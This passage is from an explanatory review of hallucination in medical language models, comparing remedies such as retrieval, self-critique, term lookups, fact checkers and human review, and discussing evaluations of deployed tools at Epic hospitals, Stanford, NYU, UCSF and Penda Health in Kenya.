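Semantic entropy could still flag the explanation. The score would be high if the cause was a heart valve in one sample, a blood clot in another and an infection in a third. But the rest of the case may make a leaking valve the obvious guess, and then all ten samples could include that same cause and the score would be low.

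Whether self-critique catches a false detail depends on the questions the model generates. "What does a cardiac spiral sign indicate?" assumes the sign exists, so it can lead the model to repeat the invention. Generating "Is there a recognized sign with this name?" instead could lead the model to express doubt, as the warning did with GPT-5.

Retrieval should find nothing about the invented sign, and reporting that would give the reader a useful clue. But an ordinary search program returns the closest passages it has, even when they match poorly. Here it might return text about spiral CT, a real kind of scan, or about real signs of heart disease. The model could then attach real references to an explanation of something that doesn't exist. Requiring a minimum similarity score would allow the search to return nothing, although a search for a real sign under an unusual name might then return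 nothing too.

Published tests of fabrication detectors may overestimate how well they catch false details planted in clinical notes. *MedFabric* (2026) criticizes the common practice of giving a detector the exact passage that settles the question. In real use, a system has to find its own evidence, which is often wrong, and there is no right passage to find for an invented sign.

A check against the patient's record could flag the claim that the sign points to a leaking valve, because that claim isn't in the note. But it would pass a summary that only repeated the sign, which the note does include.

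Human-feedback training could make the model more or less likely to accept the false sign, depending on whether the raters knew enough to doubt it. Training against a fact checker looks more promising. Baichuan's checker would find no evidence for the claim about the valve and label it Uncertain, which lowers the reward. But the model would learn to flag false details only if its training cases contained some and the checker covered claims repeated from the prompt as well as those the model added.

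### Looking up terms before answering

The most direct protection against invented terms is to check whether each term exists. Before the model answers, a program could extract every test, sign, disease and drug from the prompt and look each one up in a standard medical vocabulary. If it couldn't find "cardiac spiral sign", it would flag the term for the doctor to clarify.

Researchers have used such a lookup on models' output. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, they had models list the features of 27 patients from images, using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs of disease. GPT-4o produced 117 terms, and the researchers could not find 40 of them on the ontology's website. The same lookup would work on a doctor's prompt, but it would also raise false alarms over misspellings, local abbreviations and drugs too new for the vocabulary.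 Asking the doctor about a missing term is therefore safer than silently deleting it.

The vocabulary has to be one that experts maintain, because a web search can return invented diseases. Researchers made up a disease called bixonimania and put information about it online, and AI chatbots then presented it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that a paper in the journal Cureus cited the hoax preprints as genuine sources before it was retracted. A program that accepted any term with a published reference would have accepted bixonimania.

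A lookup can't catch the cold milk, since milk and oesophageal bleeding both exist. The program would have to check the relation between them, for example with a knowledge graph. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes such a filter, which Alber and colleagues built to screen the output of models trained on medical misinformation. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. A similar filter for incoming notes might stop some false recommendations before a model repeated them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

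Hospitals can also routinely test systems by planting false details. Omar suggests measuring how often a system passes on a false claim and whether the rate falls in the next generation of models. The researchers who studied safety reminders proposed automating such tests and repeating them after each model update.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Invented diseases must be rare in real records, so the 65% for GPT-5 is not an estimate of how often it would mislead a doctor. The nearest natural equivalent is probably a drug or test name that dictation software has garbled into a nonexistent word. If one note in 200 contained such a term, GPT-5 would accept it in about three notes per 1,000 without the warning, and in fewer than one per 1,000 with it.

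The false recommendations in discharge notes are closer to ordinary mistakes, as are the errors that models may add to a record. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* found few invented drugs or references in GPT-5's advice on cancer patients. A more typical error was to recommend zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bones, every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis, so every term in the recommendation would pass a lookup, but cancer specialists usually give the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, and generally for no more than two years.

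The planted errors are in one respect easier to detect than many real ones, because a well-informed reader could recognize the spiral sign or the cold milk as wrong from the text alone. But a note can record a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, or put a kidney stone on the wrong side, without seeming medically odd. A warning to look for errors, a vocabulary or a guideline wouldn't help a model find these mistakes, because finding them requires asking the patient or looking at the scan.

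## The remedies compared and combined

Hospitals can combine the remedies. For example, a system can retrieve guidelines, review its own answer and then check the result against the patient's record. How well this protects patients depends on how many errors each remedy removes by itself, and on whether each later remedy catches errors the earlier ones missed.

### Reported reductions in 44 studies

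Basu and Huynh's systematic review of June 2026 is the broadest attempt at a comparison. They searched for work on remedies in healthcare published between January 2019 and April 2025, found 427 records and kept 44 studies. The table shows the reductions in hallucination they report. Some studies covered more than one remedy.

| Remedy | Studies | Reported reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 18 | 30–50 |
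| Knowledge graphs | 12 | 25–45 |
| Self-reflection | 10 | 20–35 |
| Specialized training | 10 | 15–25 |
| Human review | 7 | 85–95 |

These ranges can't be used to rank the remedies because they measure different things. The figure for RAG is the reduction in factual errors on medical questions, compared with the same kind of model without retrieval. For self-reflection, the text of the review describes the 20–35% as an improvement in factual accuracy, which can't be converted into a reduction in errors without knowing the starting accuracy. A 25% improvement could raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, which removes 37.5% of the errors, or from 72% to 90%, which removes 64%.

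The most impressive figure, 85–95% for human review, has a similar problem. The review's table lists it as the reduction in hallucinations, but the text gives it as the accuracy of systems with human review. If human review raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, errors fall by half, from 20% to 10%. The review therefore doesn't establish that human review removes 85–95% of hallucinations.

The range for specialized training comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish factual statements from hallucinated ones. This range doesn't measure the effect of RLHF or of training against a fact checker. Post-hoc fact checking has no separate row because Basu and Huynh discuss verification partly under self-reflection and partly under knowledge graphs.

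Basu and Huynh did not carry out a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results and given larger studies more weight. A small study can therefore set the end of a range as easily as a large one. Most of the studies reported no standardized numbers, so the ranges rest on fewer results than the middle column suggests. Seven of the 44 studies were themselves systematic reviews, which may cover some of the same experiments as the others. Basu and Huynh rated 11 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low, and they warn that disappointing results are less likely to be published. Zhao and colleagues found that even within research on RAG, methods vary too much for easy comparison.

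More recent work has not filled the gap. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and included 21 sources, of which only five were empirical studies. In one of these, a test with 150 urology questions, RAG gave better responses than the unaided model in 88.5% of cases. With RAG, a model with 8 billion parameters also outperformed one with 70 billion that had no retrieval. But ordinary RAG made answers slightly worse in the evaluation with eighteen annotators, where most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant. Basu and Huynh conclude that retrieval from good medical sources appears to be a minimum requirement for responsible use. The evidence supports this mainly where the collection suits the questions and the search finds the right passages.

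### Eleven models on the same tests

A comparison is fairer when the same models take the same tests with and without a remedy. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, testing seven general models and four medical ones, all from 2025 or earlier, on the seven tasks of Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucination. Three tasks test reasoning: judging whether a suggested answer is right, noticing that none of the options is correct, and recognizing a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of the medical literature, for example by asking for an article's title from its PubMed number. Failing these four would matter for a model that cites references, but doctors don't need this kind of recall to treat patients.

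Prompting a model to reason step by step before answering significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, it cut the share of answers containing a hallucination from 12.4% to less than 3%, a reduction of more than three quarters.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues argue that writing out the reasoning lets a model verify itself. The comparison can't confirm this, because the reasoning may instead prevent errors. The distinction affects what a hospital can expect from newer models. Many already reason before they answer, so asking them to write out their reasoning may add little.

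An earlier version of the paper also tested internet search and retrieval from a medical knowledge graph. Gemini 2.0 Thinking resisted hallucination best, especially with search. The older and medical models had lower resistance to begin with, and the most helpful remedy varied by model. The more recent models usually made moderate gains from step-by-step reasoning. These results support adding search to a strong model, but they don't give a single figure for its effect.

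The scoring in that version also makes the results less useful for clinical work. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, and declining to answer had no separate score. Like most tests of language models, this rewarded guessing. A random guess among four options gains an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points. A second score measured how similar the answer was in meaning to the correct one, but a sentence with the wrong dose can be very similar to a sentence with the right one.

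General models outperformed the medical ones. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. The Mann–Whitney U of 27 corresponds to the general model doing better in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of one general and one medical model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning ability, not from narrow medical training.

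The data do not fully support that conclusion, because the two groups differed in more than their training. Two of the medical models in the earlier version had only 13 billion parameters and were built on an old general model. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after medical training to isolate the effect of that training. The result does show that models labelled as medical do not necessarily hallucinate less.

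A study of newer products had a similar result. Researchers at NYU Langone Health compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools made for medical professionals. The general-purpose models did better in all three areas tested, according to heise's *Medicine*, a news report on the study in Nature Medicine.

The most useful finding for choosing remedies is that physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about cause or time, not to missing knowledge. For example, a model might blame a drug for a rash that began before the first dose, even if it can list the drug's side effects correctly and both dates are in its input.

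If 68 of 100 remaining errors are of this kind, even a perfect medical knowledge base would remove at most about 32. A check against the patient's record is more likely to catch these errors, because the record contains dates. But cause is harder to check than timing. VeriFact's verdict on a patient's confusion, for example, changed with the order of the evidence. The 64–72% estimate is also uncertain. Heydari and Alavi point out that the qualitative part of the study used only 20 cases, from the New England Journal of Medicine, and that the raters agreed only moderately. Published cases tend to be unusual, so reasoning errors may make up a smaller share of errors in routine work.

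### The arithmetic of stacking

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a hospital adds three layers of protection. Retrieval removes 40% of the errors, self-critique removes 25% of those left, and a fact checker removes half of the rest. The number remaining is

100 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 22.5

This calculation assumes that the layers act independently, so an error that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Now suppose that 15 of the 100 errors escape every layer, while the other 85 fall at the same rates as before. The number remaining is then

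15 + 85 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 34

The table follows both cases and adds a fourth layer that removes half of the errors it can catch.

| Errors remaining | Layers independent | 15 errors escape every layer |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 100 | 100 |
| After the first layer (40%) | 60 | 66 |
| After the second (25%) | 45 | 53 |
| After the third (50%) | 22.5 | 34 |
| After a fourth (50%) | 11 | 25 |

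The fourth layer halves the number of errors if the layers are independent, but removes only 28% of them if the layers share a blind spot. In that case, adding more layers can't bring the total below 15 of the original 100 errors. As layers are added, the errors that none of them can catch make up a growing share of those that remain, rising from 15% at the start to 44% after three layers.

The figure of 34 depends on whether the percentages refer to all 100 errors or only to the 85 that the layers can catch. If a study found that a layer removed 40% of all 100, the layer must have removed 47% of the 85. Adjusting all three layers in this way leaves about 28 errors. The blind spot therefore adds between 6 and 12 errors to the independent estimate.

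Real layers often overlap without sharing a completely fixed blind spot. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If each check misses 20% of errors, 4% get past both when the misses are independent (ρ = 0) and 12% when ρ is 0.5. If the checks miss exactly the same errors (ρ = 1), 20% get past both and the second check adds nothing. A hospital can't work out ρ from each check's accuracy alone, so it has to run both checks on the same set of errors.

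Few studies have done so. Basu and Huynh report that combining remedies consistently worked better than using one, and cite a 40–60% reduction in hallucinations from combining retrieval with validating the statements the model was least confident about. If the effects of RAG and self-reflection were independent, the ranges they give for each would predict a combined reduction of 44–68%. The measured range is slightly lower, as it would be if the two remedies caught some of the same errors, but the numbers come from different studies and the gap is too small to mean much.

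In the postoperative test by Prabha and colleagues, the unmodified model got 18 of the 120 relevant questions wrong, RAG alone 10, fine-tuning alone 11, and the combination four. If the two remedies had acted independently, the combination would have got about six wrong (18 × 10/18 × 11/18). They seem to have worked well together, although a difference of two answers could easily be chance. Retrieval and fine-tuning also act in quite different ways, which makes them a favourable pair to combine.

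### Why layers fail together

The most obvious cause of shared failure is using one model to both write and judge an answer, as in self-critique. Using a second model should help, but perhaps less than it appears to. Heydari and Alavi describe a test of eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy problems. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that a patient's sex didn't fit the diagnosis, so a majority vote among the systems would have missed the error. Three quarters of the systems also overlooked contraindications, which are reasons a patient should not receive a drug.

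Lu, Liu and colleagues' *MHB*, a benchmark of complex clinical tasks, found a similar pattern. All the models tested struggled with the same traps, such as fabricated data and nonexistent guidelines, and even the best one had a hallucination rate of 29.1%. Both tests involve older models, and newer ones may avoid these traps, but a second company's model still can't be counted as a fully independent reviewer.

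Combined remedies can also share a source. If a retrieval system and a fact checker both search a collection that contains last year's levofloxacin guideline, the model copies the old dose and the checker finds support for it. The doctor then sees an answer with a citation and a passed check, although both rest on the same page. If the developer had also trained the model against that collection, all three remedies would have the same weakness. Giving the checker a separate, regularly updated source would remove this dependence.

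Preference training can add confident errors, which tend to escape both semantic entropy and self-critique. Training against a fact checker overlaps with running the same checker on the finished model, because the training removes mostly the errors that the checker can find. The checker will then catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. If it caught half of the errors before training, a hospital shouldn't assume that it will catch half of them afterwards.

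Sometimes all the layers lack the same information. If none of three layers has a patient's laboratory results, none can detect that the standard levofloxacin dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. Giving the results to any one layer would help more than adding a fourth layer without them.

A good second layer therefore works from different evidence, even if it is less accurate by itself. In the earlier example, retrieval from guidelines leaves 60 of the model's 100 errors. Suppose 20 of those 60 contradict the patient's chart. A second guideline check that catches 30% of the original errors might find only five of the 60, if most of the errors it catches are ones retrieval has already removed. A chart check that catches 15 of the 20 contradictions would remove three times as many, though it would not catch the other 40.

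### Web verification in MedROAD

MedROAD V2, an electronic medical record system with an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, is one of the few combinations of remedies for which both the benefits and the drawbacks have been measured. The assistant draws on retrieved medical literature and must then verify clinical content with a web search. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026), a paper about the system's successor, restates V2's finding that mandatory verification cut the overall hallucination rate from roughly 10% to roughly 3% but made replies take three to five times as long.

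That is a reduction of about 70%, higher than the review's range for any technical remedy. A reply that took two seconds would take six to ten, a delay that a doctor reading a treatment plan could probably accept. But the evaluation covered only 50 cases, assessed by two physicians, so the exact rates are uncertain. The largest category of hallucination was fabricated citations. A web search can readily check whether an article exists, but it may help less with an error about cause or about one patient's kidneys. The same reduction therefore shouldn't be assumed for a system that makes mostly other kinds of mistake.

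Boulanger doesn't apply it even to MedROAD V3, which predicts which heart patients in intensive care are about to deteriorate and uses a language model to write a three-sentence alert explaining the risk. V3 uses no retrieval and cites no articles, which removes the main source of error in V2. But it has no web verification, so Boulanger expects the errors that both versions can make, such as an unsuitable recommendation, to occur at the higher rate for unverified output.

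V3 relies instead on a filter that rejects an alert if it contains a number that wasn't in the data given to the model. This would catch an invented dose or laboratory value, but not a wrong drug named without a dose, or bad advice that quotes every number correctly. A web search could catch some of those errors but cannot check the patient's latest lactate level. Boulanger therefore considers the two checks complementary, and they are a good example of layers that use different evidence.

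Each added check can also reject correct text. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of correct statements, together they flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The first version of V3's filter treated the digits in a patient's anonymous reference code as clinical values and didn't count the system's own alert threshold as a permitted number. It would therefore have rejected both example texts it was tried on, though every clinical number in them was correct. Boulanger fixed both faults, but the filter's false-alarm rate on a larger set of texts marked by clinicians is still unknown.

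When an alert fails a check, V3 replaces it with a fixed template that uses no language model. In the example, the trend in the patient's blood pressure had lowered the predicted risk, while lactate and heart rate had raised it. The language model correctly named lactate and heart rate. The template picked the factors with the largest effect in either direction, so it gave the blood pressure trend as a main reason for the high risk. All the template's numbers matched the data, so with the filter repaired, its alert passed every check despite this mistake.

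## AI-written summaries in working hospitals

However many automatic checks a hospital uses, the final check is usually a clinician who reads the text before anyone acts on it. Summaries of patients' records are a good test of this review because hospitals already use them on a large scale. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, reported more than 16 million uses a month of its Art Insights feature by February 2026, according to the consultancy Galen Growth. Epic's count is unaudited.

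### Epic's summaries at seven hospitals

Epic's Inpatient Insights summarizes a hospital patient's record for a clinician who needs to catch up on the case. Inova Health System introduced it to reduce clinicians' mental load and help them review charts faster, according to AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026).

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released a preprint evaluating the tool in a seven-hospital system, where it had written 706 summaries for 445 hospital stays. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers built an automated detector that checks each claim in a summary. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in those summaries as hallucinations, or about seven of the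 roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

On the five summaries used for validation, the detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of 295 claims and disagreed on nine. This is a good result, because if about 12% of the claims were hallucinations, a detector that flagged nothing would have agreed with the physicians only 88% of the time. But disagreements at this rate could still change the overall hallucination rate considerably, depending on whether they were false alarms or missed errors. The table applies the same rate of disagreement to all 40,452 claims.

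| The nine disagreements | Corrected hallucination rate (%) | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 8.7 | 3,535 |
| Five false alarms, four misses | 11.5 | 4,632 |
| All misses | 14.8 | 6,003 |

Nine disagreements is also a small number to extrapolate from. Even if the 295 claims were independent, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.7%, which widens the range for the hallucination rate to roughly 6–17%. The claims came from only five summaries, so they weren't independent, and one unusual patient could have supplied most of the disagreements. Still, at a rate of 6%, a typical summary would contain three or four hallucinations.

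Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, which goes further than the evidence. The detector is sometimes wrong, and even a correctly flagged claim may not be an invention. In the VeriFact test, for example, one summary's claim was unsupported because it gave the wrong reason for an intubation that did take place. The rate also doesn't measure harm, because a wrong date for a routine blood test counts as much as a wrong dose of a blood thinner. Clinicians would have to grade the seven flagged claims in a typical summary one by one to learn how many could hurt someone.

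The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. This may leave out less information than it seems to, because clinicians often copy text from one day's note to the next, and a recent note can contain most of what a reader needs. But an unused note may hold the only account of a bad reaction to a drug, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure such omissions.

The summaries also varied between runs. When the researchers had the tool produce 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors who open the same patient's file could therefore read different accounts of the case. Some of this variation may be harmless, because two accurate summaries can include different facts.

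In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure is worryingly high, given that the detector flagged about one claim in eight in the summaries, although Yesil Science takes it as a sign of distrust.

### Stanford's pilot

A smaller deployment at Stanford produced much more reassuring figures. Its tool, MedAgentBrief, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. Every night it wrote a draft from the admission note and daily progress notes, refined it and checked it for hallucinations. According to epocrates, the tool linked each statement to its source note. The system then emailed the draft to the patient's doctor, who could use, edit or ignore it.

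The pilot ran from August to October 2025 on a unit with 11 attending physicians, and JAMA Network Open published the results in May 2026. The unit discharged 384 patients, and the physicians used the tool's text for 219 of them, or 57%. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing, one was likely to cause moderate harm, and none was likely to cause severe harm.

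According to epocrates, many of the omissions were events that happened after the overnight draft or data recorded outside the notes. Fact checking against those notes would not have restored them, but the discharging doctor, who was there, could add them.

The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The study had no control group, so other changes on the unit could have contributed. As Stanford (2026) acknowledges, the physicians saved less time than they thought. Among the seven with earlier data, the median time spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

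### What voluntary feedback misses

The safety ratings depend on which summaries the physicians chose to rate. They gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't. A doctor may ignore a draft for lack of time or because it is bad. If doctors ignored drafts because they were bad, the worst drafts were the least likely to be rated.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of the used summaries and 40% of the unused ones could cause harm. About 14 of the 100 rated summaries, 88 of which were used, would then be potentially harmful, compared with 23% across all 384 discharges. Feedback that comes mostly from used summaries can therefore make a tool look safer than it is. This bias matters more for judging the tool than for patients, because an unused draft does no direct harm.

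One hundred ratings are also too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of summaries could cause severe harm, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Doctors can report only the errors they notice. If a physician misses a wrong date, the mistake enters the record and goes unreported on the feedback form. This may partly explain why Stanford's physicians found hallucinations in 2% of summaries, while a detector used by Epic's evaluators flagged 12% of claims. With about 60 claims in each summary, that rate would put at least one flag in almost every summary if the flags were spread evenly. But the two tools differ, Stanford's had a built-in hallucination check, and its physicians counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. Running the same detector on Stanford's summaries would show how much of the gap comes from errors the physicians missed.

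Hospitals can get much less feedback than Stanford. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In the pilot, 31 physicians used the software for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. A hospital that wants a reliable error rate should choose the notes for review at random and give someone time to read them.

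### Editing against the clock at NYU

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested what happens when busy doctors correct a draft. They took 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health from December 2023. Each had two accounts of the hospital course, one by the original clinician and one by an early Epic tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) edited both without being told who had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text.

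The main measure was the percentage edited, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the draft into the final version, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The residents edited 31.5% of the average AI draft and 44.8% of the average clinician-written text, partly because the AI drafts were longer. The number of characters changed, 617 for the AI drafts and 782 for the clinicians' texts, did not differ significantly. Editing also changed the meaning of the AI drafts less than that of the clinicians' texts.

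Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without being told which was which. They rated the AI-drafted versions as more complete and found no difference in overall quality. But they judged the clinician's version to have fewer false statements in 26% of the 200 comparisons, and the AI-drafted version to have fewer in only 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the reviewers attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

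The result fits automation bias, because the lighter editing might mean that the residents trusted fluent text and let its errors through. Small and colleagues list this bias among the possible causes, along with the model, the prompt and the study design.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. The residents didn't officially know which drafts came from a machine, although they may have recognized the style, so if they trusted the AI drafts too much, the reason may have been the good prose. The AI drafts may also have started with more errors. If an AI draft contains ten errors and a clinician's text contains five, a resident who is equally careful with both and corrects 60% of the errors in each leaves four in the first and two in the second. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that plants the same errors in the same texts and labels some copies as a colleague's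 work and others as a machine's.

Three minutes may also be unrealistically short, as Small and colleagues acknowledge. The tool's models are old and could take in so little text that it had to write summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround. The evidence for automation bias in summaries is therefore weaker than the study's headline numbers make it look, but a quick edit by a trained doctor still left more false statements in the AI-drafted summaries than in the clinicians'.

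NYU Langone has since added a link from every fact in a summary to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. The links make suspicious claims quicker to check, but they help less when a claim doesn't seem suspicious, and they don't help with facts that the summary leaves out.

### Physicians' own summaries

Neither these tools nor doctors write perfect summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by doctors and GPT-4 Turbo for 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4 Turbo wrote a narrative of each stay from the notes, and physicians looked for errors in it and in the original doctor's version without knowing who had written which. The table gives the average number of errors per summary.

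| Type of error | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omission | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucination | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The doctors' summaries contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's, though the difference was not significant. Some of the doctors' hallucinations may have been true, because doctors can add something they heard in conversation but didn't write in the notes. The reviewers liked the two kinds of summary equally. Both scored low on a harm scale from 0 to 7, with 0.84 for the model's and 0.36 for the doctors'. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm, and ten of those 11 were omissions.

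Later comparisons differ on whether AI or physicians leave out more. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covered 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians who didn't know which summaries were AI-written rated the two kinds about equally correct, but the AI summaries less complete. Each pair had two reviewers, and both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of pairs and the AI summary in 85.3%.

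A study at Stony Brook University found the opposite. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports that physicians preferred the AI summary for 95% of 60 long hospital stays and found fewer omissions in it. The stays lasted 7 to 21 days, compared with 3 to 6 at UCSF, and a doctor condensing three weeks of notes is more likely to miss something. The Stony Brook team also designed its system around what doctors need to know after discharge. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the severity and likelihood of harm did not differ significantly between them.

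For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, the relevant comparison is between the summary the next doctor receives now and the one that doctor would receive with the tool, after whatever review actually takes place. The UCSF study compared unreviewed AI drafts with finished human work, so review could improve the AI's result. To match the doctors, a reviewer would have to cut the model's errors from 2.91 to 1.82, removing 37% of them and adding none. The reviewer would also have to restore half of the omitted information, which means noticing facts that aren't in the draft.

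NYU did compare edited versions of both, and the AI-drafted ones were more complete but less accurate. That may be an acceptable trade, since most of the dangerous errors at UCSF were omissions. But Small and colleagues didn't assess harm, so their study can't show whether patients would benefit.

### AI as a second reader in Kenya

The best evidence that an imperfect model can improve care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where the clinician writes the record and the model checks it. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. As the officer fills in the electronic record, a program called AI Consult sends the entries, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The program then shows green if the model finds no problem, yellow for minor issues and red for critical ones. The officer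 can follow the advice, change it or ignore it.

Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated visits by clinicians with and without access to it. Those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI estimated that, used across Penda, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, and finding fewer errors on review doesn't necessarily mean patients were healthier.

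A later randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed the patients and was published in Nature Medicine on 26 June 2026. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff who didn't know the assignment telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a "treatment failure", such as unresolved symptoms that brought them back, an unplanned trip to emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

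Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, and it corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

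The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest benefit. Its design also tended to hide any effect, because officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could exchange advice, and Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. So the trial didn't show that the tool makes patients better, though its results make a large effect in either direction unlikely.

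The officers' notes did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, notes written with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decision-making, but some of the improvement may be in the writing, because the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. The trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, although some of those groups were small.

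The tool can matter a great deal for individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have missed the problem on any other day and credits the tool with catching it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Good advice that clinicians left unused

The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the Penda trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were not justified.

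This is the opposite of automation bias. The officers lost far more by ignoring good advice than they could have lost by accepting all the bad advice. This may also explain why better advice did so little for patients, and it is consistent with Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which many physicians left a model's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. A hospital that trains its staff only to distrust AI output could lead them to ignore even more good advice.

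The review of red alerts is limited too, because it can't show how often the tool gave a green signal to a dangerous plan. But such a miss does less damage because the officer makes the plan before AI Consult checks it. If AI Consult overlooks an error, the plan goes ahead as it would have without the tool, unless the officer had become less careful in expectation of a warning. An error by a summarizing tool, however, is one the tool has introduced, and only the reader can catch it before it affects the patient.

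Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm attributable to the tool. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it were admitted to hospital or died, far too few for a comparison. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare.

The model behind AI Consult cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the average saving of $0.15 on antibiotics. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

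### What clinician review catches and what it costs

Review works best when the reader already knows the patient. Stanford's physicians could spot a missing event because they had treated the patient, and that knowledge is not available to any automatic check. A clinician who opens an Epic summary to catch up on an unfamiliar patient is much less able to spot errors, despite needing the summary more.

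In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians commented on 208 AI summaries of real patients' charts. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but in one potentially harmful error, a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart) as "severe" instead of "moderate". The difference can affect whether a patient is offered a new valve. Both words are plausible, so a doctor would have to open the heart scan report to find the mistake.

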